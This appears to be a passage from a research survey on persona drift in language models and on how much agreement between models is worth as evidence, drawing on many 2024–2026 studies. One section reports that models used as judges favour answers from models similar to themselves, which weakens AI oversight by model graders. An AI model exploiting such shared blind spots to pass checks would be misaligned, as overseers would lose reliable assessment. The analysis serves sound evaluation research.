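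The two unfiltered chains started 0.11 apart and ended 0.02 apart, as expected if both were heading for the same state. But the chain that began with natural text was still dropping quickly, from 0.38 in generation 7 to 0.31 in generation 10. Neither chain has been shown to level off, and their scores could separate again. Running more generations would show whether the chains reach the same state, as would adding human text to a late generation and checking whether its effect wears off.

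The experiment also left out the older human text that developers can keep in their training data. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which keeping it prevented collapse. Each chain used the output of only one kind of model, whereas real web text contains the output of many. Phrases common in the output of one company's models could therefore spread to another's through web text, and this design can't detect that.

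## Why does a model told to disagree often drift back?

A user who wants less predictable answers can tell a model to argue against the common view, or to play someone quite unlike a helpful assistant. Even if the first reply is more unusual than the model's second most common answer, the tenth may be much closer to what the model would have written without the instruction.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD talking to a friend about school. Each conversation lasted 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, a panel of four models rated the latest messages for 18 symptoms, such as losing focus, with a maximum total score of 54. The average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last, although the system prompt describing the student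 never changed.

Researchers call this persona drift. A model can drift for several reasons, and some of them move it somewhere other than its default, so drift is not always a return to an attractor, even though it looks like one.

### A simple model of the return

Relaxation is the gradual return of a model to its default behavior after a prompt has moved it away. To see what it would look like, let *d* be the distance from the default. Suppose that each turn removes a fixed fraction *k* of this distance, while any continuing instruction adds a push *u*:

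d(t+1) = (1 − k)·d(t) + u

The numbers here are invented for illustration. If *k* = 0.2 and there is no further push, about half of the effect disappears in three turns and about 11% remains after ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). With a steady push of *u* = 0.1, *d* settles at *u*/*k* = 0.5, where the push and the pull cancel out, whatever its starting value.

A system prompt stays in the conversation, so it acts more like a steady push than a single one. If a persona fades anyway, either it started above its resting level and is relaxing toward it, or the prompt's influence is weakening, which is closer to forgetting the instruction.

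The ADHD scores fell by about 8 points between the first two ratings and then by about 2.4 points per rating. The formula predicts this slowdown, but the decline could also slow because scores can't go below zero or because a student who has already described the lost homework moves on to other subjects. The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence about the cause.

### How strong is the default character?

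One possible cause is that post-training makes the assistant character very strong. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes while it writes. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average activations for these roles to the activations for the model's ordinary behavior.

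Pushing the activations along this axis changed how fully the models took on a role. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen 3 32B normally gave its name as Qwen. After a push away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

In one of their conversations, a prompt told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved the model further from the assistant end, while requests for ordinary explanations moved it back into the normal range. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns, after consistently going along with earlier requests of this kind. Lu and colleagues call this an "Assistant attractor". But the model moved back after requests for ordinary explanations, so the conversation doesn't show that it would have done so on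 its own.

A model can also stay close to its default behavior from the start. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) told Qwen 2.5 14B to play a student who is bad at mathematics. It still solved 91% of the problems, compared with 92.5% when told to play a good student.

Dong and colleagues then amplified the system prompt. Their method compares the model's token probabilities under the persona prompt with those under a default prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

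p(token) ∝ p_persona(token)^(1+α) / p_default(token)^α

The system-prompt strength is α, and α = 0 gives the ordinary output. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.70 under the persona prompt and 0.95 under the default, while a wrong answer has 0.30 and 0.05. The right answer's probability falls to 22% at α = 1 and to 3% at α = 2. In the experiment, the bad student's score fell to 31.5% and then to 11%. The persona prompt had therefore already shifted probability toward wrong answers, but not far enough to change most answers.

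The default is stronger in some models than in others. OLMo 3.1 32B scored only 19% when playing a bad student without amplification. These tests also used single replies, so they measure how far a prompt moves a model at first, but not how quickly the effect wears off.

Unusual opinions may be hard to adopt for a similar reason. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) gave three small models the backstories of people who had answered a large American survey. With a prompt alone, the models matched only 27% to 29% of these people's answers on average. The researchers blame a pull toward generic answers, as when a model assumes that a climate activist must oppose nuclear power. But a backstory often doesn't reveal someone's view on a given question, so missing information may explain part of the failure.

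### Does the instruction lose its hold?

Another possible explanation is that the instruction has less effect as the conversation gets longer. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk for eight rounds under different system prompts. For example, one might be told to answer in French and the other to sound joyful. At each round, the researchers asked a test question, and a short program checked whether the reply still followed the instruction. Averaged over 200 conversations, compliance fell substantially within the eight rounds.

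They then looked at attention, the weight the network gives each earlier token when it writes the next one. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed nearly level within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, that share would have fallen smoothly with every token.

Li and colleagues point out that attention to the system prompt and adherence to it decline together, but this doesn't prove that one decline causes the other. They also tried increasing the model's attention to the system prompt. This kept the model following its instruction with less loss of performance than two other methods, which modestly supports a causal link.

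But length alone probably isn't the cause. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions, where many of them drifted away from the usual assistant style. When a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier text with a summary. This should undo the drift if length caused it, but the average score changed by only −0.03 across 169 such replacements. The summaries could have carried some of the drift forward, so this result doesn't completely rule out an effect of length.

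*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) describes a software fault that actually removed an agent's instruction. The agent, named Paul, ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The software put Paul's persona in the system prompt on the first turn of a session but left it out of every later turn, while keeping the conversation history. After a series of automated status checks, the agent began to talk about Paul as someone else.

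Sessions failed because the persona was missing from the system prompt, not because of the repeated checks that Fraile Navarro first suspected. With the persona in the system prompt on every turn, none of 20 test sessions failed, even after 15 checks. Without it, 37 of 40 failed, including all ten that had only one check, and more checks didn't make failure more likely. Putting the persona back restored Paul in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

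This is more like a switch than a gradual return to default at 20% per turn. It also shows that a persona can last if the system prompt stays in place, at least with this one model and an undemanding role, since playing Paul doesn't require a model to be inattentive or bad at mathematics.

### The model's own replies and its partner's

Models also imitate what they have already written. In another of Fraile Navarro's tests, the persona prompt was again missing, but the conversation history was a chat full of Paul's personality instead of a status check. The agent remained Paul in all 20 sessions. The two histories differed in several ways, so we can't say which difference mattered, but earlier replies can evidently maintain a persona for at least one turn.

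*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) measured a similar tendency in pairs of models that debated who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. Giving a verdict in one round multiplied a model's odds of giving it again in the next by 8.3 for GPT-4.1, 4.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model may repeat its verdict partly because it finds the same reasons convincing again, and not only because it imitates its earlier answer.

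Imitation reinforces whichever stance the model took in its earlier replies, so it should help a model that disagrees well from the start. If the model slips, though, each polite concession becomes an example for the next reply. Imitation could therefore speed up a drift that something else started.

Another cause may be a tendency to agree. Li and colleagues found that their models lost their own instruction and gradually took on their partner's. This differs from returning to the default, although the two would look the same if the partner wrote like an ordinary assistant. Ko and Geiping also found that their debaters grew more agreeable, and they cite a 2024 study by Baltaji and colleagues in which encouraging debate made personas less stable. A contrarian role may be especially hard to maintain because the model has to resist its partner in every reply.

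### Does the drift level off?

In the simple model, a steady push leads to a steady distance. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argue in *Drift No More?* (2025) that real conversations behave this way. They had models play customers with a goal, such as exchanging an order. They also had models rewrite a text under fixed rules while new requests conflicted with those rules. At each turn, they computed the KL divergence between the model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which they used as the standard for following the goal. This measures distance from the instruction, so here a higher number means more drift.

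The divergence mostly fluctuated around a constant level instead of growing. To test for a pull toward that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

This is the earlier equation with *k* = −*b* and *u* = *a*, so the resting level is −*a*/*b*. All six fitted slopes were negative, which the researchers interpreted as a restoring force.

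The results are better evidence that drift stayed within limits than that anything pulled it back. Three of the slopes lie within 0.05 of −1, and a slope of −1 means that the next value doesn't depend on the current one. Random noise around a fixed average also gives a slope near −1, because an unusually high turn is usually followed by a more ordinary one. The steepest slope, −2.44, would make deviations grow from turn to turn, which can't be right if the drift levels off. The rewriting conversations had only eight turns, too few for a reliable estimate.

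The ADHD persona, by contrast, was still fading at turn 28. Leins and colleagues suggest that conversations about a task may keep reminding the model of its goal. For example, a shop assistant asks about the order, whereas the student's friend never mentioned the persona. In the simple model, the shop assistant's questions would supply part of *u*. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only what the conversation partner brings up.

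### Contrarians that keep disagreeing

Debates test instructions to disagree more directly. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's original prompt told the models to put finding the correct verdict first. An adversarial version told them to prioritize convincing their opponent, and a balanced version told them to give agreement and correctness equal weight. The table shows how often a pair still disagreed after up to four rounds.

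| Pair | Original | Balanced | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.5% | 12.9% | 15.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.4% | 7.3% | 23.9% |

The adversarial instruction made models change their verdicts less often and left more debates unresolved. Its effect is larger than it looks, because Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed at the start of only 34% of the original debates. If that share stayed the same, about 54% of their initial disagreements remained unresolved under the adversarial prompt, compared with 28% before.

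Differences between the models remained when the prompt changed. Under the original prompt, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3% of its debates with Claude, while Claude changed its verdict in 28%. The balanced prompt made GPT-4.1 more flexible, but still much less flexible than the other two models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that the balanced prompt didn't raise the rate of agreement, but their figures show a rise for two of the three pairs.

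Four rounds are too few to show a slow drift back, and trying to win an argument isn't the same as holding an unusual view. *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) came closer to testing a persistent contrarian. Two copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, both given a contrarian debater persona, argued about 100 topics for five rounds under a neutral moderator. The average embedding distance between the arguments in a round fell at first and then stayed roughly flat. Many debates ended with the two sides still far apart.

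In a separate set of debates, Reza replaced the neutral moderator with one who looked for common ground. The final positions were more alike, and fewer debates ended in strong disagreement. The debaters had the same persona in both sets, so some of a contrarian's apparent shift toward agreement may come from other participants who push for it. But embedding distance is an indirect measure of agreement. Two contrarians could both reject a popular opinion, and their arguments would look alike even though both models were following their instructions.

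Other models drift away from their default without being told to. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to their default when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. *ContextEcho* also found drift in coding, but in far longer sessions, including one of 9,643 steps. Some models changed almost at once, others changed after tens of steps, and one hardly changed.

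The latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where a model's next reply fell on the Assistant Axis. This suggests that each message largely resets the position, which in the simple model would mean a *k* close to 1 and a different *u* on every turn. The previous position could still have some effect that these figures hide, because successive messages in a conversation resemble each other. A stricter analysis would predict each position from both the message and the previous position.

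Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only "loosely" to the assistant character. These cases don't fit a general rule that models return to their default behavior. Whether a model told to disagree keeps disagreeing seems to depend at least as much on what its partner says next as on how long ago it received the instruction.

### Telling relaxation from forgetting

The easiest way to check whether a model has lost its instruction is to ask what the instruction was, using a copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't act as a reminder in the original. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work by their own group in which models still described their persona consistently when asked, even though it had already faded from their spontaneous behavior.

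The opposite can happen too. After Paul's user objected to being ignored, some of Fraile Navarro's agents went back to chatting normally. When asked who was talking, only 1 of these 18 agents answered as Paul, compared with all 17 that had the persona in their system prompt. Normal-looking replies are therefore weak evidence that a persona has survived, and a test has to check for the trait itself.

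One could test whether a long context weakens an instruction by placing a long neutral text between the instruction and the model's first reply. If the persona is already weak in that reply, the loss can be explained without a gradual return over several turns.

Repeating the whole instruction just before every reply would keep it equally close to each one, so any remaining drift would have to come from something other than distance. Leins and colleagues nearly tested this in an extra set of conversations, where they repeated the persona five times instead of three. The score still fell by an average of 2.1 points per rating, almost as much as the 2.2 points with three repetitions. But each repetition applied to only one reply, and the student gave two between ratings, so half of the replies had no fresh reminder.

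If the drift is relaxation toward a default, a model playing a scattered student and one playing an obsessively tidy student should also move toward the same ordinary behavior, and the one that starts farther from it should move more per turn. Giving the partner an unusual persona would show whether the model returns to its default or copies its partner. Finally, one could replace the model's earlier replies with ones another model wrote fully in character. If the drift stopped, the model's imitation of its own earlier slips would be a likely cause.

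### What reminders cost

Reminders work, but the effect of each one fades until the next. In the simple model with *k* = 0.2, a push of 0.5 every four turns makes *d* swing between 0.85 and 0.43. It averages 0.625, as it would with a steady push of 0.125 per turn, so spacing out the reminders doesn't change the average if each one is proportionally stronger.

Leins and colleagues saw similar swings. They gave three reminders per conversation on a fixed schedule. The score barely moved over intervals that contained a reminder and fell by about 5 points over intervals that didn't. This difference somewhat overstates the effect of the reminders, because the steep early decline came before the first one. The table compares the main methods.

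| Reminder | Final score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Two fixed sentences, three times | 10.9 | 22% |
| The full persona, three times | 13.2 | 35% |
| New instructions aimed at the latest lapses | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending a fixed reminder only after the score had dropped gave no clear overall advantage over sending it on a schedule. The tailored instructions did far better than the fixed ones, but the same symptom ratings both guided the instructions and measured the result, so the model may partly have learned what the test measured.

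The fixed reminders need little extra computation. Repeated three times, the two-sentence version adds about 60 words for the model to read, and the full persona adds about 500. The tailored method needs much more computation. To keep 14 replies in character, it could use up to 24 sets of ratings, plus a separate model to write the instructions. The four judges agreed closely, so one might be enough. Leins and colleagues didn't measure the total computation or whether the corrected conversations still sounded natural.

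Dongre and colleagues restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. This lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a model judge's scores by 16% to 27%. In the rewriting task, the estimated resting level fell for two models but rose slightly for Llama 3.1 70B, so restating the goal doesn't always help.

Amplifying the system prompt has more drawbacks than repeating it. The method computes each token's probabilities twice, once for each prompt, and needs access to the model's raw scores. Strong settings also damage other behavior. At α = 2, the good student's mathematics score fell from 92.5% to 75.5%. When Llama 3.1 8B was restricted to one specialty, such as medicine, the share of questions it accepted within that specialty fell from 99% to 44%. Acceptance of such questions fell in all five models that Dong and colleagues tested, although they describe it as stable.

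A reminder can also preserve a bad start. The tailored instructions were meant to return each conversation to its own first score, so a student who began as a caricature would have remained one.

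## How much evidence is agreement between models?

When several assistants give the same answer to a factual question, most people will trust it more than they would trust one assistant alone. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785. Suppose that five people vote on a yes-or-no question, that each is right 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

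10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

If nine voters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90.1% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that this figure approaches certainty as the group grows. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 31.7% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

The theorem assumes that voters are independent. If one voter is right 70% of the time, five voters that always give the same answer, such as five copies of a model, are also right 70% of the time.

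In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured where real models fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. Individually, the models were right between 64% and 72% of the time. In a simulation, nine independent judges with the same error patterns reached a correct majority about 94% of the time. The real majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

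### Agreement as evidence

The jury theorem predicts how often a majority will be right before anyone votes. Someone who has already seen the answers needs Bayes' rule:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agreement on the answer if it is true) / P(agreement on the answer if it is false)

Suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and five independent models, each right 70% of the time, all answer "yes". The fraction is (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69, so the probability that "yes" is right is 98.6%. If the five models are identical, the user sees the same five replies, but the fraction is only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and the probability is 70%.

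When a question has more than two possible answers, two wrong models may still disagree. Let *c* be the probability that two models are both right, *w* the probability that both are wrong, and *s* the chance that two wrong models give the same wrong answer. Then

P(right, given agreement) = c / (c + s·w)

The value of *w* depends on whether the models fail on the same questions. Researchers usually express this as the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for two equally accurate models that always fail together. If each model is wrong with probability *p*, then

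w = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the version for models with different error rates. The table shows how often an answer the models agree on is right when each model is right 70% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | s = 0.01 | s = 1/3 | s = 0.6 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 94% | 90% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 99.7% | 91% | 85% | 77% |
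| 0.78 | 99.6% | 89% | 81% | 72% |

Agreement between models is excellent evidence if their wrong answers almost never match, even if they fail on the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so when the models' errors have a correlation of 0.78, their agreement is worth little more than one model's answer.

These are averages over many questions. On a single question with a popular misconception, such as the capital of Australia, models could agree on the wrong answer more often than on the right one.

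### The effective number of models

Averaging estimates reduces their random errors, but less so if the errors are correlated. Suppose that *n* models each estimate a quantity with error variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models, meaning the number of independent models that would carry as much information:

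n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation | 2 models | 5 models | 9 models | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.78 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. Five models with a correlation of 0.78 count as about 1.2 independent models, and a thousand would count as fewer than 1.3.

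The errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent models. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed this effective number, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Ambiguous sentences explain only part of the correlation, because the effective number was only 2.7 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label.

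The formula does not detect a bias that all the models share, because correlation measures only how errors vary around their averages. If five models each overestimate a distance by 10 km on average, and their errors are otherwise independent, the formula counts them as five independent models, even though averaging their estimates leaves the 10 km bias in place.

The formula also uses only the correlations between pairs of models. Suppose that three models, A, B and C, each get half of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. No model fails on the first quarter of the questions, only A and B fail on the second, only A and C on the third, and only B and C on the fourth. Every pair of models has an error correlation of 0, but the majority is right 25% of the time. Suppose instead that all three fail on one quarter of the questions and each fails alone on a different quarter. Every correlation is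 again 0, but the majority is right 75% of the time. The formula gives three effective models in both cases.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports that all 67 models in a panel failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and models that all fail don't necessarily agree, since each could give a different wrong answer.

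### How often models share a mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured *s* directly. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to calculate how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | If wrong picks were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
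| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than the random rate. The most extreme pair was Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they chose the same option on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models. Someone who checked one of these models against the other would have learned almost nothing about whether an answer was right.

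Random picking is a weak baseline, because wrong options aren't equally plausible and some models favor certain letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found such letter preferences across 24 models, although the pattern depended heavily on one very small model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used a baseline that accounts for each model's letter preferences. On 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of these, or 71%, compared with the 38% expected under the baseline. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, but the result for Claude Opus 4.7 could have been due to chance. So letter preferences don't explain the overlap, at least in this small sample.

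The baseline doesn't account for tempting wrong options, but they make agreement weaker evidence, just as any other cause of shared errors would. If most models choose the same wrong option, a second model that agrees with the first may have made the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues also found that, with accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face. This is unsurprising, since a company often reuses its training data and sometimes a whole base model.

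Accuracy mattered more on HELM. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on 60% of the questions that both get wrong. The figure is 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. They don't establish why. One possible reason is that strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are concentrated on questions with a very tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key.

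Agreement between stronger models can still deserve more trust, because they make fewer mistakes. If two models are each right 90% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.6 and *s* = 0.74, the answers they agree on are right 95% of the time. For two models that are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.4 and *s* = 0.6, the figure is 85%. But the second model's agreement adds slightly less in the stronger pair, multiplying the odds of being right by 2.0 instead of 2.4.

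### A measure that allows for chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of how similar they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

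Observed agreement is the matching probability Σ p(a)q(a), averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *r*₁ and *r*₂, and every question has *k* options, it is

r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)/(k − 1)

For two models that each average 0.70 on questions with four options, the agreement expected by chance is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they match 76% of the time, CAPA is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. Unlike some earlier measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

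Two models can get a positive CAPA score just because the same questions are hard for both, even if they don't tend to make the same particular mistakes. Suppose both models are always right on half of the questions. On the other half, each is right 40% of the time, independently of the other, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the three other options. The models match on every easy question and on 28% of the hard ones, or 64% overall, which gives a CAPA of 0.25.

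Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose clearly with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably isn't the main reason for the trend. This also weakens the idea that strong models share mistakes just because only the hard questions are left to get wrong. The trend was stronger among post-trained models, which fits the earlier evidence that post-training pushes models toward the same answers.

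### Models that grade models

Companies often use one model to grade another's answers, and a passing grade is a form of agreement. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and CAPA, a measure of similarity between models.

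Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. Adjusting for the graded model's true accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

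A model used as a judge can favor related models without identifying their answers as theirs. If the judge and the model it grades have learned the same falsehood, the judge will mark the wrong answer as right.

Kim and colleagues saw the same effect when they used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. The resulting scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and too low for more accurate ones. A perfect model would score only 70% against a judge that is right 70% of the time. Agreement with a judge is therefore least informative about models that are better than the judge.

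### A correlation that good forecasters would also have

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, which had already recorded their outcomes. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Spiro concludes that the models act like "a single oracle with noise" and puts their effective number at about 1.3. The formula above gives 1.2 for three models and approaches 1.3 as the number of models grows.

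But when two forecasters answer the same question, their errors are measured against the same outcome. If the event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above 0% is too high. So even excellent forecasters tend to err in the same direction.

To see how much this matters, suppose that half of all events happen. Two forecasters each get a private clue that points the right way 70% of the time, and the clues are independent once the outcome is fixed. Each forecaster says 70% if the clue points to "yes" and 30% if it points to "no", so both are perfectly calibrated. If the event happens, a forecaster's error is −0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.7 with probability 0.3, for an average of −0.42. If it doesn't happen, the average is +0.42. Hence

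covariance = 0.42² = 0.176

variance = 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

correlation = 0.176 / 0.21 = 0.84

This is higher than any of the three correlations Spiro measured, even though the forecasters' clues are independent. If each clue is right with probability *q*, the correlation is 4*q*(1 − *q*). It is 0.36 when the clues are right 90% of the time, and 1 when both forecasters always say 50%.

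In this example, *q*(1 − *q*) is also the forecasters' average squared error, known as the Brier score. The three models had Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.18. Comparable forecasters with independent clues would have correlations of roughly 0.64 to 0.73, and the measured correlations are only slightly higher. Spiro repeated the analysis without questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. The Brier scores were then between 0.21 and 0.25, so comparable forecasters with independent clues would have correlations of at least 0.85. The measured correlations averaged 0.78.

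This benchmark is rough, because the real models weren't perfectly calibrated and the events may not have split evenly, but it shows that a correlation of 0.77 on this measure isn't good evidence of shared mistakes. A better test would compute the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. In the example, both correlations would be 0. Any correlation that remained for the real models could come from a shared bias or from the same public information, and either would make a second forecast less useful.

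Spiro's paper contains better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Their combined forecast is still about 11 points too high, no matter how their remaining errors are related.

Other studies also count models' agreement on correct answers as correlation. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on which packages involve cryptography. The variance in "yes" votes per package was 3.1 times what it would be if each model independently had an 8.2% chance of voting "yes" on every package, so the study counts the five models as 1.6 independent ones. But five perfect models would all vote "yes" on exactly the packages that involve cryptography. If those made up 8.2% of the total, the variance would be five times the expected value,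 and the same method would count the five perfect models as one.

### When all four models are wrong

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models from different companies ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write it from right to left. Each model was right on 75% to 82% of the 3,000 items. On 172 items, all four gave the same wrong answer. At those accuracy rates, independent errors would have led all four to be wrong together on only about five or six items.

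Part of the difference arises because some questions were harder than others. The hardest was whether a script is used for religion, which had an average accuracy of 52% and accounted for 75 of the 172 unanimous errors. But if the models had erred independently, they would have made at most about 16 unanimous errors on that question, so they failed together far more often than its difficulty explains.

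Fukui emphasizes correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between the models' patterns of error. These correlations compare only ten numbers per model, one for each question, so they show that the models tend to go wrong on the same kinds of question. When Fukui compared the models' accuracy on each of the 300 scripts, the correlations were 0.37 to 0.58. The lower figures are more relevant to someone asking about a particular script.

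The answer key is also open to dispute, and a language model helped to code it. According to the key, the Mongolian and Manchu scripts aren't used for religion, but Fukui acknowledges that people used both extensively to copy Buddhist texts. Without the religion question, 97 unanimous errors remain.

Some of those look doubtful too. The key lists Arabic and hiragana, one of the Japanese scripts, as having no diacritics, and all four models contradicted it. Arabic can mark short vowels with small signs above and below the letters, and hiragana adds two small strokes to turn "ka" into "ga", so there is a good case that the models are right. An answer key is worth checking when several models all contradict it.

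Faulty answer keys could affect the other studies as well. Ding noticed a few science questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabeled. If two models give the right answer to such a question, the researchers will record it as a shared error. This would inflate the measured similarity of accurate models most, because they are the most likely to find the right answer.

### Where errors scatter

Models can also agree because they are both correct, without sharing any habit or bias. A sum has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two models that both get 8,317 have probably both added correctly. This case is in the first column of the table of agreed answers, where agreement is almost conclusive evidence that the answer is right, even if the models fail on the same questions.

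We can compare the two kinds of question using Ding's data. Fifty-three people collected 50 answers per question from versions of GPT-4.1. Some questions came from GPQA, a science test with four options per question, and others from AIME, a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Ding found that the answers a model repeated most consistently were more often right on both tests, but the rank correlation was between 0.20 and 0.38 on GPQA and between 0.31 and 0.59 on AIME. It was higher on AIME for every model and prompt.

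This is a model's agreement with itself, and agreement between different models could behave differently. The models are also old, and their accuracy was low. Of the GPQA answers that the full GPT-4.1 gave at least 80% of the time, 48% were wrong.

Some of that consistency came from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions twice. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in the original order and both shuffles on only 56% of the questions, compared with 35% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement is therefore a stricter test when the options are shuffled, or when they are removed and the model has to write its own answer.

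Even on questions where models' errors coincide, agreement can help people decide what to check. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time. When at least one disagreed, the majority verdict was right 63.1% of the time. A person who checked only the split verdicts would find about 250 of the majority's 280 mistakes. They would have to check 681 of the 1,000 pairs, though, and would miss 29 mistakes that all nine judges made. Independent judges would have made almost no unanimous mistakes.

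### Finding shared errors without an answer key

People often ask models questions because they don't know the answers, so they can't measure how often the models are wrong together. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of these shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give each model a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they share an error.

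Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they both also accept the true claim. The check reveals 6 of the 10 shared errors.

Gorbett and colleagues applied this to 15 open models and five collections of claims. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. With the check alone, they could establish that at least 11% were false.

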